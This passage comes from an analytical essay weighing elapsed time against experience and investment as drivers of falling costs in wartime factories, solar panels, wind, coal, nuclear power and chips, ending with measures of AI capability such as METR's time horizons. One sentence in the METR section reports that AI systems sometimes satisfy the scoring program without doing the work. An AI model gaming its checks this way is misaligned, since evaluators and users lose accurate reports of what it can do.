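The time trend is harder to interpret than the learning rate. Lafond and colleagues call it exogenous, but it includes every steady improvement unrelated to a product's own output. Some of that improvement may have come from research that the war paid for, in which case the trend is not truly exogenous. Federal research spending grew very fast in these years, but Lafond and colleagues could not find monthly figures for individual products. If research lowered costs while rising along with both time and experience, the regressions would overstate the effects of both. They doubt that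 this explains their results, because military research often aimed at better weapons, which may have cost more to make.

Field (2023), in *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, calculates that total factor productivity (the output obtained from a given amount of labour and capital) fell by 3.7 per cent a year across American manufacturing between 1941 and 1944. A general advance in manufacturing should have pushed that figure up. The upheaval of war may have hidden some underlying progress, and labour hours are a narrower measure than total factor productivity. But a time trend of 2.2 per cent a month, which would cut the labour in a product by 23 per cent a year, looks more like a result of the war effort than something that would have happened anyway.

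None of these studies observed a technology on which all work had stopped. The cost records for a model end when its production ends. While output of the M-20 was low, Ford was still building it, and engineers and other factories were still working on related problems. The time trend therefore estimates how costs change when one product's experience stops growing in an economy running at full capacity. It cannot show whether costs would keep falling if research, investment and related production also stopped.

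The shipyards offer some evidence on whether a stoppage would undo earlier gains. Argote, Beckman and Epple estimated in 1990 that only 3.2 per cent of the yards' production knowledge survived a year, a result that Mishina found hard to explain. Thompson's *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (2007) used fuller records that accounted for changes in the mix of ships, and found far less forgetting, possibly none. Less forgetting would make a halt easier to reverse, but both estimates come from yards that were still building ships.

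## What do energy technologies show?

Energy technologies have much longer cost records than the wartime factories, and their records span many design changes. Engineers have also broken down some of the costs in enough detail to trace where the savings came from. The answer matters to governments because they have subsidised solar panels partly in the hope that larger sales would make them cheaper.

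### The fall in solar costs

A solar module, or panel, is a set of connected silicon cells that turn sunlight into electricity. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) puts the cost of solar electricity at roughly a ten-thousandth of its 1957 level. Module costs have fallen by about 12 per cent a year since 1990, and a typical module cost 26 cents per watt of capacity in 2023. The other costs of building a solar farm, such as installation and permits, have fallen about as fast.

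*Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* (Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik, 2018) cites earlier studies that put the learning rate for modules at about 20 per cent since the 1970s, but the exact figure depends on the data. *How well does Learning-by-doing Explain Cost Reductions in a Carbon-free Energy Technology?* (Nemet, 2006) compares the two most comprehensive surveys of module prices and finds a rate of 26 per cent in one and 17 per cent in the other. If the industry grew by 15 per cent a year, modules would reach 30 cents a watt in 2039 at the higher rate and in 2067 at the lower one.

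Modules were already below that price in 2023, largely because the industry grew much faster than 15 per cent a year. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) reports that solar energy production rose by an average of 44 per cent a year over three decades. With growth of 40 per cent a year, Nemet's two learning rates would have given dates in the late 2010s and late 2020s. Anyone who uses an experience curve to predict when a technology will become cheap must therefore also predict sales. The slope of the curve can also change. Solar costs began to fall more slowly around 1980, and forecasts from the 1970s proved too optimistic.

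### Where the savings came from

In Nemet's data for 1980 to 2001, cumulative capacity accounts for 98.5 per cent of the variation in solar prices when both are on logarithmic scales. To find out whether experience was the reason, Nemet built a separate model from seven measurable factors, including factory size, the price of silicon and module efficiency, which is the share of sunlight a module turns into electricity. The model calculates how much each factor's yearly change should have altered the price. If efficiency doubles, for example, the price per watt halves. For factory size, Nemet borrowed a rule from chip manufacturing, under which doubling a plant's output cuts unit costs by about 12 per cent.

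The price of solar panels fell from about $25 a watt in 1980 to under $4 in 2001. Nemet attributed 43 per cent of the fall to larger factories, 30 per cent to better efficiency and 12 per cent to cheaper silicon. Nemet also considered how much experience had contributed to each. Factories grew because firms expected more demand and could raise the money, and some firms with hardly any manufacturing history built large ones. The German company Q-Cells started making cells in 2001 with a 12-megawatt line and reached 50 megawatts within two years. Silicon became cheaper mainly as a side benefit of the computer industry. Practice clearly helped firms make larger wafers (the thin slices of silicon that become cells) and discard fewer faulty products, but together these accounted for only about 5 per cent of the fall.

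Nemet's model leaves more than half of the fall in module prices from 1975 to 1979 unexplained. In those years the main buyers changed from satellite operators to users on the ground, who could accept modules designed to last 5 years instead of 20. Modules for satellites sold for 2.5 times as much per watt, and the shift away from them could account for $22 of the $28 that the model leaves unexplained. An experience curve fitted to those years would attribute the whole fall to learning, even though part of it came from selling a simpler product to customers who were less willing to pay.

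Kavlak and colleagues studied costs instead of prices, and started from an equation for what a module costs to make. In simplified form, it reads:

cost per watt = (silicon + other materials + factory costs) / (power output × yield)

Factory costs include labour, electricity, maintenance and equipment, and they fall as plants get bigger. Yield is the share of products that work. The difficulty is that the savings interact. Using less silicon, for instance, saves less money once silicon is cheap. Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik dealt with this by treating the whole change as a long series of tiny ones and adding up each variable's part. For efficiency, the result is:

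saving = typical cost × ln(new efficiency / old efficiency)

The typical cost is a kind of average of the costs at the start and end of the period. Between 1980 and 2001 the cost of a module fell from $29.07 to $4.08 a watt, and the typical cost, summed over the three kinds of cost in the equation, was about $12.30. Efficiency rose from 8 to 13 per cent, and ln(13/8) is about 0.49. Multiplying $12.30 by 0.49 shows that better efficiency saved about $6 a watt, or 24 per cent of the total fall in cost. For a variable that affects only some of the costs, such as the price of silicon, the calculation uses only those costs.

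| Source of savings | Nemet, 1980–2001 | Kavlak and colleagues, 1980–2001 | Kavlak and colleagues, 1980–2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger factories | 43% | 8% | 11% |
| Module efficiency | 30% | 24% | 23% |
| Price of silicon | 12% | 18% | 16% |
| Less silicon used | 3% | 15% | 14% |
| Larger wafers | 3% | 11% | 11% |
| Yield | 2% | 7% | 7% |
| Other materials | Left out | 22% | 21% |
| Other or unexplained | 7% | −5% | −4% |

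The two studies disagree most about factory size. Nemet assumed that larger factories reduce every cost, whereas Kavlak and colleagues applied the effect only to costs other than materials. Nemet also left out glass, metal paste and other materials as too cheap to matter, but Kavlak and colleagues found that savings on these materials were larger than savings from the falling price of silicon. These shares therefore depend heavily on how each model divides up the costs.

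They also depend on the period. After 2001 the typical factory grew from 13 megawatts of modules a year to 1,000, and larger factories accounted for 36 per cent of the fall in cost between 2001 and 2012. Their share for the whole period is only 11 per cent because it is measured in dollars, and $25 of the $28 fall came before 2001. Experience curves and time trends describe percentage falls. Weighting the two periods by their percentage falls would make the later years count for much more and raise the share of larger factories to about 19 per cent.

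### Research, scale and practice

Kavlak and colleagues then sorted these savings by the kind of activity behind them. They counted a change as research if it needed a laboratory or an experimental production line, and as learning by doing if it came in small steps from routine manufacturing. They counted savings from bigger factories and bulk purchases as economies of scale. Research produced 59 per cent of the fall in cost between 1980 and 2012, economies of scale 22 per cent and learning by doing 7 per cent. Most of the rest came from silicon that became cheaper because of the chip industry.

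The figure for learning by doing includes only better yield. Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik counted larger wafers and reduced silicon waste as research, but they accept that learning by doing may also have contributed to both. If both were attributed entirely to learning by doing, its share would be about a third. Research is also a broad category, covering government laboratories, universities and companies. Nemet concludes in *Solar Photovoltaics* that no single cause accounts for most of the improvement.

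These breakdowns make it hard to believe that solar panels became cheap mainly because workers got better at making them. Production could still have played the less direct role that Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen saw for it, in which expected sales encourage research. In this case, expected sales could also have encouraged bigger factories. If sales had collapsed, government laboratories could have carried on, but companies would have had less reason to do research. Some of the savings from scale might also have been lost, because they depend on a factory's current output.

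Kavlak and colleagues estimate that at most 23 per cent of the fall in solar costs came from progress outside the solar industry, such as chip makers' methods of growing and slicing silicon crystals. Publicly funded solar research could also have continued without sales, but it would have stopped if governments had stopped paying for it. The steady fall in solar costs over time therefore doesn't show that they would have fallen at the same rate without sales or public funding.

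### Batteries and wind

Way and colleagues report that battery costs have also fallen by roughly 10 per cent a year for several decades, while production has grown exponentially. Because time and cumulative production rose together, their effects are again hard to separate. When Way and colleagues tested experience curves on past battery data, most of the later costs were within the forecasts' 95 per cent ranges. But like Nagy and colleagues, they used actual production figures for the forecast period, and a good fit does not show that production made batteries cheaper.

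Baumgärtner and Farmer found that wind turbines have become about 4 per cent cheaper each year since 1980, but that the other costs of building a wind farm have not fallen on average in almost three decades. They suggest that turbines became cheaper partly by getting bigger, which also made them harder to install. Solar modules stayed about the same size, so installers could standardise their work. If these trends continue, the cost of wind power will level off at about $35 per megawatt-hour, because the costs that are not falling will make up more and more of the total.

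Thus neither decades of experience nor the passage of time made wind farms cheaper to install. A single curve fitted to the total cost would hide this, and its forecasts would become too optimistic as turbines made up a smaller share of the cost.

### When costs stop falling or rise

Nuclear power did not get cheaper with either time or deployment. In the 1970s it was growing about as fast as solar, wind and batteries have grown more recently, according to Way and colleagues, but its costs rose. An experience curve fitted to those costs has a negative learning rate, and a time trend slopes upwards. Either line can describe what happened, but an analyst who assumed at the start that nuclear power would improve like solar would have been badly wrong.

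Coal power has a longer and better documented record. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (McNerney, Farmer and Trancik, 2010) reconstructs the cost of American coal-fired electricity from 1882 to 2006, with much the same approach as Nemet's for solar. The cost fell by 90 per cent between 1902 and 1970, then rose by 57 per cent between 1970 and 2006.

More efficient plants produced 55 per cent of the fall in the cost of coal-fired electricity before 1970. The earliest plants turned less than 3 per cent of the energy in coal into electricity, and by the 1960s the average was about a third. Another 26 per cent of the fall came from running plants for more of the time, which spread the cost of building them over more electricity. Demand may have become steadier through the day as people found uses for electricity besides lighting. Little of this gain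 depended on the design of coal plants, but an experience curve fitted to the total cost would still have included it in the effect of experience.

Efficiency then stopped improving in the United States. Plants were close to the limit of the usual steam cycle, and raising their temperature and pressure brought smaller and smaller gains. Fuel costs now depended mainly on the price of coal, which had fluctuated for 130 years with no long-term trend. McNerney and colleagues argue that coal prices set a fluctuating floor under the cost of coal power. Raising efficiency from 33 to 43 per cent would cut fuel costs by only 23 per cent, and nothing close to the earlier tenfold gain in efficiency could happen again.

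The rise after 1970 had different causes. Building a plant cost twice as much per kilowatt in 1987 as in 1970, partly because new laws required utilities to control pollution. Among the main additions, sulphur scrubbers raised construction costs by about 15 per cent and cooling towers by about 6 per cent. Plants also took longer to build. These causes explain only part of the increase, but McNerney, Farmer and Trancik make the general point that a cost trend may break when a product has to meet new standards. A coal plant with pollution controls was no longer quite the same product. Stricter safety standards could have had a similar effect on nuclear plants.

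Coal power stopped getting cheaper even as time passed and cumulative production grew, because its cost also depended on physical limits, a traded fuel and the law. Way and colleagues say that the great majority of technologies have not become much cheaper after inflation. The cost of capturing and storing carbon dioxide, for example, has not fallen in 50 years of commercial use. Researchers who study solar panels and batteries have chosen technologies that improved, so a learning rate of 20 per cent is a poor first guess for an unfamiliar technology.

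### Forecasts that assume deployment lowers costs

Way and colleagues used experience curves to model the future of the whole energy system. They compared a fast transition, in which the world stops using fossil fuels by about 2050, with a scenario in which fossil fuels remain dominant. For solar, wind, batteries and electrolysers (machines that use electricity to make hydrogen), they assumed that costs fall as cumulative production rises. They ran many simulations to allow for uncertainty in the learning rates and for random shocks.

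The fast transition was cheaper in about 80 per cent of cases. The expected saving up to 2070 was about $12 trillion at a discount rate of 1.4 per cent a year, and about $5 trillion at 5 per cent. These figures exclude any benefit from limiting climate change.

Way and colleagues trusted experience curves mainly because the alternatives had done much worse. They examined 2,905 projections of solar costs for 2010 to 2020 from the large models that inform climate policy. On average, the projections showed costs falling by 2.6 per cent a year, and all showed falls of less than 6 per cent. Costs actually fell by 15 per cent a year. Many of the models also used experience curves, but their builders had added minimum costs, and real solar costs repeatedly fell below them. Way and colleagues found no evidence for such minimums and left them out. Farmer, who worked on that study, now expects a minimum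 cost for wind because of the installation data, so a minimum may be reasonable when it comes from a component that has long failed to improve.

Some of the fall in costs might have happened without deployment. If so, as Nordhaus argued, an ordinary learning rate overstates the effect of deployment. In the wartime data, experience explained only about half of the fall. Way and colleagues write that experience does not directly cause costs to drop, but accompanies things that do, such as effort and research. They chose the experience curve partly because it fits the intuition that more effort brings more progress.

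They also repeated the whole exercise with time trends and reached similar conclusions. This strengthens the finding that a fast transition saves money, but the reason is different under a time trend. Early purchases then do nothing to make later panels cheaper, and the savings come from replacing expensive fuels with something that is becoming cheap. Governments would then have much less reason to pay extra for a technology while it is still expensive.

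The two models' forecasts should soon begin to diverge. Baumgärtner and Farmer calculate that if solar and wind kept growing at current rates, they would supply all the world's useful energy by about 2036, so growth has to slow before then. They forecast that solar power will cost about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050 under a time trend and $12 to $15 under an experience curve. Even that gap may not show which model is right, because the 95 per cent range in Way and colleagues' forecast for 2050 runs from about $2 to $40.

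Regressions on renewable energy that include a time trend have not settled the matter either, since the results of Papineau and of Söderholm and Sundqvist are mixed. Research was the largest item in the breakdown of solar costs, which may explain why Söderholm and Sundqvist's time trend overlapped mostly with research spending. The time trend in such a regression may largely measure research, which governments and firms can cut.

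### What subsidies can be shown to have caused

Kavlak and colleagues estimate that policies to expand the market, such as guaranteed prices for solar electricity, produced about 60 per cent of the fall in module costs between 1980 and 2012. The figure includes all the savings from scale and learning by doing, and half of those from research. They chose half because companies paid for roughly half of the research, and they assumed that private money lowered costs as much as public money did. If private research had achieved nothing, which they consider unlikely, the figure would be about a third.

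Even the lower figure, 60 per cent, is better read as the share of the fall that came through activities that subsidies encouraged than as the share that subsidies caused. Crediting subsidies with the whole 60 per cent would mean attributing every saving from scale and practice to policy, but some customers would have bought panels without help. Operators of remote telephone relays and navigation buoys were already using panels in the 1970s. Some companies might also have paid for the same research in the hope of later profits.

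Comparisons between countries do not solve the problem. Chinese modules cost about a sixth as much as those in protected markets such as Japan, but the two markets differ in many ways besides subsidies. Baumgärtner and Farmer credit China with about half of the tenfold fall in solar costs since 2006. They also say that China accounts for only 0.05 per cent of the decline since 1957, but this figure compares recent savings with the enormous cost of the first panels. On a logarithmic scale, which tracks percentage changes, the tenfold fall since 2006 makes up a quarter of the entire decline.

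When the cost of installing solar panels in one country differs from the cost elsewhere, most of the gap closes within about seven years. Baumgärtner and Farmer think this may be because countries learn from each other. If a subsidy in Germany also made panels cheaper in France, comparing the two countries would understate the subsidy's effect. A country that stopped installing panels might likewise still benefit from most of the later fall in costs.

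The strongest case for subsidies rests on the size of factories. A typical plant made 1 megawatt of modules a year in 1980 and 1,000 in 2012, and nobody would build the larger one without expecting to sell what it made. Subsidies helped create that demand, and larger plants were the biggest single source of savings after 2001. To work out how much of those savings the subsidies caused, an analyst would need to know how many panels people would have bought without them, which a breakdown of manufacturing costs doesn't show.

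## What do semiconductors show?

The time trend began with computer chips, which improved almost on schedule for decades. Economists have also measured how much research and production experience went into them, so chips can help show what that schedule depended on.

### Moore's two forecasts

In 1965, Moore forecast that the number of components per chip at which each component costs least would double every year. That number is lower than the most an engineer could fit on a chip regardless of cost. Moore later admitted that he had "blindly extrapolated" the trend, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley’s foundation stone* (2015).

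The forecast held, and Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, put the growth since 1959 at about 65,000-fold. The largest chips had about 20 times the area, and finer lines fitted about 32 times as many components into the same space. Together these explain a factor of 640. Moore attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", such as wasting less of the surface on wiring and on gaps between components.

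The smooth yearly trend had combined three kinds of engineering: larger chips, finer lines and cleverer designs that wasted less space. Moore expected chips to keep growing and lines to keep getting finer, but the best designs now wasted so little space that cleverness could add at most another factor of four. He therefore predicted that the doubling time would lengthen to about two years by the end of the decade. This was roughly right, since a factor of 640 over 16 years is a doubling every 21 months.

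People often quote a doubling time of 18 months, which is neither of Moore's figures. Brenner (2001), in *More on Moore's Law*, points out that Intel's processors had doubled about every 26 months since the early 1970s. Over 25 years, doubling every 18 months gives a 100,000-fold increase, compared with 3,000-fold for doubling every 26 months.

### Four measures that slowed at different times

Moore's components were mostly what people now count as transistors, the tiny switches that do a chip's computing. People now also use "Moore's law" to describe trends in clock speed (how many steps a processor takes each second), the cost of each transistor, and how much computation a dollar buys.

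Clock speed levelled off first. Moore argued in 1965 that smaller components could run faster on the same power per unit of area. This stopped being true in the mid-2000s, when chipmakers could no longer lower voltage in proportion to transistor size. Faster chips then ran too hot, and ordinary processors have stayed at a few billion cycles a second since.

Transistor counts kept rising, but more slowly. In 2010, the industry was already forecasting that counts and densities would double only every three years after 2013, according to an archived version of Wikipedia's *Moore's law*.

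Cost per transistor depends on the price of manufacturing as well as on density. If a new process doubles density but makes each wafer 60 per cent more expensive, each transistor becomes only 20 per cent cheaper. Many in the industry say the decline in cost slowed in the early 2010s, though manufacturers disagree about how severe the slowdown has been. TechPowerUp reports that Lisa Su, who runs the chip designer AMD, told an interviewer that each generation now brings less improvement in density and energy use, and listed transistor costs among the difficulties.

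Computation per dollar can improve even when transistors do not, because designers can give more of the chip to the calculations that customers need most. This approach has kept AI chips improving quickly. Claims that Moore's law ended in a certain year, or that chips improve with time, are therefore hard to assess without knowing which measure they refer to.

### Why the schedule could hold while effort grew

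The two-year interval between generations of chips came partly from planning, since nothing in physics requires it. Each generation needs new design software, chemicals and lithography machines (which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon). Different companies supply these, so a chipmaker that is ready early gains little if its suppliers are not. From the 1990s, industry groups published roadmaps setting out what each kind of equipment would have to achieve and by what year.

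Companies could then treat the trend as a target and spend whatever it took to stay on schedule. Progress would then follow a straighter line when plotted against time than against money, even though it would have stopped without the money.

Another reason is that engineers have to find out what goes wrong with one generation of a process before they can design the next, and extra money cannot remove all of the waiting. Researchers demonstrated the basis of extreme ultraviolet lithography in 1986, but chipmakers did not use it in mass production until about 2019. The forum essay *The pace of progress, 4 years later* describes how they repeatedly put off the switch by getting more out of older machines, for instance by printing one layer in several passes. Where such delays limit progress, doubling the budget will not double the speed, though a large enough cut could still slow things down.

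Better chips also help engineers design the next ones, because designers lay out and test circuits on computers. Moore suggested in 1965 that automated design might one day turn a logic diagram into a finished circuit without any special engineering. This feedback should speed up progress, while the growing difficulty of shrinking transistors should slow it down. The two effects could roughly cancel and leave a straight line. However, figures on research effort suggest that the feedback was not enough by itself to offset the difficulty.

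### Eighteen times as many researchers

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, estimated that doubling chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They divided the total research spending of chipmakers and equipment suppliers by the wages of highly skilled workers to get the number of researchers the money could have hired. They then divided the growth rate of density by that number to get research productivity. Because they assumed density doubled steadily every two years, an 18-fold rise in effort means an 18-fold fall in productivity.

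These figures give an estimate of β, the parameter in the research-effort model that measures how fast ideas get harder to find. The 18-fold increase in research effort between 1971 and 2014 is a growth rate of about 0.067 a year, and doubling every two years is a rate of about 0.347. If doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace of progress (λ = 1), β is 0.067/0.347, or about 0.19.

With this β, if the industry had frozen research at its 1971 level, density would have doubled about 10 times by 2014 instead of 21 or 22 times. That is a rise of about a thousandfold instead of three-millionfold, and by the end each doubling would have taken nearly eight years. If researchers duplicate a lot of one another's work (λ = 0.5), density would have doubled about 13 times. A freeze would have slowed progress greatly, but chips would still have become far better.

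This calculation assumes that research caused the gains, which Bloom and colleagues did not test. Chip companies had more money to spend as their sales grew, and someone who believes in the time trend could say that much of the extra research was unnecessary. That is hard to believe, because it would mean competing firms wasted most of a rapidly growing budget for four decades.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* raises a different objection, to the word "harder". Commenting on an earlier draft that put the increase in researchers at 25-fold, it notes that chips had become about 32 million times as dense. The next doubling would add 32 million times as much density as the first, so needing 25 times as many people for it is unsurprising. Measured by absolute gains, each researcher now achieves far more. This is a fair criticism of the claim that ideas are getting harder to find, but it doesn't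 support elapsed time as the driver of progress, because steady percentage growth still came with a large and continuing rise in research.

### Practice on memory chips

The evidence on production experience comes mostly from DRAM, the standard memory chips in computers. When a new chip first goes into production, as many as 90 per cent may be faulty, but with experience this can fall below 10 per cent. That change alone cuts the cost of a working chip to about a ninth of what it was.

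Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, used quarterly shipments by 32 firms between 1974 and 1992. They had no cost data, so they inferred costs from market prices, using a model of competition in which firms with larger market shares earn larger margins. They estimated an average learning rate of 20 per cent across seven generations of chip.

They then added a time trend to test whether the result still held. Each generation is named for its capacity in thousands (K) or millions (M) of bits.

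| Generation | Learning rate | Learning rate with a time trend added |
|---|---|---|
| 4K | 21.5% | 22.0% |
| 16K | 28.7% | 20.1% |
| 16K, 5-volt version | 14.0% | 18.5% |
| 64K | 22.9% | 22.1% |
| 256K | 19.6% | 21.3% |
| 1M | 18.4% | 1.3% |
| 4M | 18.7% | 31.5% |
| 16M | 16.0% | 6.7% |

The average barely changes, at 18 per cent, and Irwin and Klenow take this as broad support for their result. But the estimated learning rate falls almost to zero for the 1M chip, and for the 4M chip it rises so much that the estimates imply costs would have gone up over time if experience had stayed constant. Collinearity produces unstable estimates like these. Irwin and Klenow also cite a 1992 study by Gruber, who found no significant learning for DRAM after including time and current output. The first five rows are still fairly good evidence that experience lowered costs, since adding time did not remove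 the effect.

A firm learned about three times as much from making one more chip as from a rival making one more. But its rivals together had usually made more than three times as many chips as it had, so it learned more from them overall than from its own production. Firms learned as much from foreign rivals as from domestic ones. A company or country that stopped making chips could therefore have made up some of the learning it missed, as long as others kept making them.

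Production experience carried over poorly from one chip generation to the next. Irwin and Klenow found a meaningful effect in only two of the seven cases they could test, from 4K to 16K and from 256K to 1M. Seven firms successfully entered the market for the 64K chip without having made the 16K chip. Each generation lasted only three to five years, so experience is a much better explanation for why a given chip got cheaper than for why denser chips kept arriving.

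Even within a generation, "practice" may not accurately describe how chipmakers improve. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* attributes the learning curve to deliberate work on raising yields, not to production volume as such. It also finds that companies lose some knowledge when they move a new process from the plant that developed it to another. Irwin and Klenow could not measure research done after production began, so their learning rates probably include some of its effects.

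Under a 1986 trade agreement with the United States, the Japanese government pressed its chipmakers to produce less, for reasons that had little to do with technology. Irwin and Klenow found that this affected output of the 64K and 256K chips much as a 25 per cent rise in Japanese costs would have, but they did not examine whether making fewer chips slowed the firms' learning.

### Progress before production

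Funk and Magee (2015), in *Rapid improvements with no commercial production*, examined 13 technologies whose cost or performance improved considerably without any commercial production. The gains came from research in which scientists created new materials, changed how they made the devices, or shrank the devices' features.

An experience curve cannot account for this, because it predicts no progress while cumulative production stays at zero. The research-effort model can, because laboratories were spending money throughout, often in the hope of later sales, and could buy instruments and materials that other industries had already improved. The cases therefore provide no evidence of progress without research. Funk and Magee chose technologies that had improved, so their cases show that progress without production is possible but not how common it is.

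### Years against investment

In January 2026 a participant in an online discussion about AI forecasting had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, plot Moore's law up to 2010 against calendar years, annual industry spending and cumulative investment. Calendar years gave the best fit, with cumulative investment only slightly behind and annual spending clearly worse. Allowing three years for investment to take effect made no important difference. The participant concluded that someone in 1990 who forecast chip progress from investment would have done badly.

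This was a quick AI-generated plot, so the small gap between years and cumulative investment deserves little weight. The participant stopped at 2010 because the original trend ended at about that time, but this leaves out the years in which the time trend failed. The participant thought cumulative investment would do better after 2010, though perhaps only because companies invested less once progress became harder.

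One respondent asked why a moderate cut in investment would not slow the trend if a huge cut would break it. Defenders of the time trend have no good answer. Some effect should remain even if, as they could argue, other influences obscure small changes or companies compensate for them.

The same person noticed that each doubling of cumulative investment had gone with more progress as the years passed, when one would expect less as chips approached physical limits. They suggested that this was because much of the work has to happen in sequence and because better chips help to make better chips. A simpler explanation may be that progress continues at a steady rate over time while cumulative investment grows by a smaller percentage each year. Each doubling of investment then takes longer and so covers more progress, as follows from Sahal's identity. The pattern therefore favours elapsed time,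 but only weakly given the data.

Other participants preferred the experience curve because it did slightly better across the 62 technologies that Nagy and colleagues tested, or suggested that chip investment had grown too steadily to provide much evidence. The second point seems right, because until about 2010 the industry had no long, deep cut in investment that would have distinguished between the two explanations.

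### Chips for AI

The years since then are more revealing, because shrinking transistors has become much harder while spending on AI chips has risen sharply. *The pace of progress, 4 years later* checks a forecast from late 2021 against the record up to about the start of 2026. Apple's M1 processor was among the densest chips when it was released in 2020. The densest chips on sale about five years later were only around 35 per cent denser, whereas doubling every two years would have made them more than five times as dense. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had started mass-producing a newer generation, but no products containing it had appeared.

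Memory density has improved more slowly. SRAM, the fast memory built into processors, did not shrink between TSMC's 5-nanometre process and the main version of its 3-nanometre one. TSMC and Intel say their next processes will raise SRAM density by a little under 20 per cent. DRAM density now doubles about once a decade. AI chips spend much of their time moving data in and out of memory, so these limits affect them more than many other products.

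Yet AI chips themselves have improved very quickly. Designers have filled them with grids of simple circuits that multiply and add many numbers at once, which is most of what an AI model needs. They have also switched to shorter numbers, which take less circuitry to process but are less precise. This switch makes progress hard to measure, because some of the increase in operations per second comes from making each operation simpler. For operations of the same precision, *The pace of progress, 4 years later* reports that computation per unit of energy rose about 2.9-fold over roughly four years, a figure that is also an AI model's estimate.

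Manufacturers also combine more silicon in each product. Moore wrote in 1965 that it might be cheaper to build large systems from smaller, separately packaged parts. Nvidia more than doubled the transistors in its chips in two years, from 80 billion in the H100 of 2022 to 208 billion in the Blackwell chip of 2024. But Blackwell consists of two large pieces of silicon joined together, each with only 30 per cent more transistors than the H100. Customers therefore pay for twice as much silicon, and computation per dollar rises less than the transistor count does.

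Around 2021, the roadmap forecast that half the distance from one line to the next, for the finest lines on a chip, would fall to 8 nanometres in 2028. It now forecasts 2033. The roadmap attributes the delay partly to better packaging and to moving power lines to the back of the chip, both of which save space without finer lines. *The pace of progress, 4 years later* leaves open whether the delay means that shrinking has hit a barrier or that engineers keep finding easier improvements to make first.

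New manufacturing processes take many years to develop, so the surge in AI spending since 2022 has not yet had its full effect on chipmaking. If transistor density starts growing faster again in the early 2030s, that will be evidence that investment can overcome some of the growing difficulty of improving chips. If it does not, the industry will have spent far more for slower progress, as the research-effort model predicts when the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than research effort.

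## Does AI capability follow the calendar, or compute and spending?

AI ability has no natural unit, such as dollars for the cost of an aeroplane or transistor counts for chips, so forecasters had to build measures of it before they could ask what drives it. The two best known are METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index. Both have risen for years, and faster from 2024. The computation behind AI systems has also grown steadily, so the effects of time and compute are as hard to separate as those of time and production were in older industries.

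### Ability in hours of human work

METR introduced its measure, the 50 per cent time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and defines each task's length as the average time taken by those who succeed. An AI system then tries each task about six times. METR fits a curve showing how the system's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and the time horizon is the task length at which the curve reaches 50 per cent.

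The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI works on them. AI systems usually finish several times faster than people. A model with a two-hour horizon also does not have an even chance on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

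From 2019 to 2025, the longest horizon doubled about every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. METR found that an exponential curve fitted this growth much better than a straight line or a hyperbola (a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date). Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR does not use release dates to calculate any system's horizon. The exponential pattern therefore comes from the results rather than the method.

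The pace has since picked up. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a doubling time of about 129 days after 2023, with a 95 per cent range of 104 to 158 days. That is about sevenfold growth a year, and the forum post *METR Time Horizons* puts the recent pace as high as tenfold a year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. At the old pace, that gain would have taken nearly nine months.

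The newest figures are also the least reliable. The range for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge it. METR warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable, and the longest so far is roughly 17 hours, according to Globaia. Metavert reports that reviewers rejected at least 16 per cent of the apparent successes on tasks of more than eight hours, since AI systems sometimes satisfy the scoring program without doing the work.

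The growth rate of METR's time horizons is better established than the horizons themselves. METR had no usable human times for 29 per cent of its tasks and relied on an expert's estimate instead. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis with allowances for uncertain human times and for people who tried and failed. A consistent error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. One untested possibility is that METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which could make the doubling time wrong too.

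METR updated its evidence in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) examined skills that matter for AI research. The update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Growth was still exponential on some tasks, but the systems did worse where success depends on judgement. When METR asked the systems to design new tests of AI ability, its staff found none of the designs useful.

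### An index built from many tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models. Epoch AI estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark by finding the values that best fit all the scores. Two models' ratings can then be compared even if they share no benchmarks. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets the scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

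Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* finds that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards. ECI scores from before 2023 are very uncertain, so the earlier rate is less reliable than the later one. METR's time horizons also started growing about 40 per cent faster in October 2024.

An apparent change of slope can result from the choice of curve, so Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight kinds of curve on four measures of ability. It fits each curve to the early data, checks the curve's predictions against later models, and repeats this with more data each time. Progress sped up on three of the measures: the ECI, METR's horizons and an index of mathematics tests. Two separate straight lines described these three best, one for reasoning models and one for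 the rest. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, and OpenAI released the first, o1-preview, in September 2024. The line for reasoning models starts higher and rises two to three times as fast as the other.

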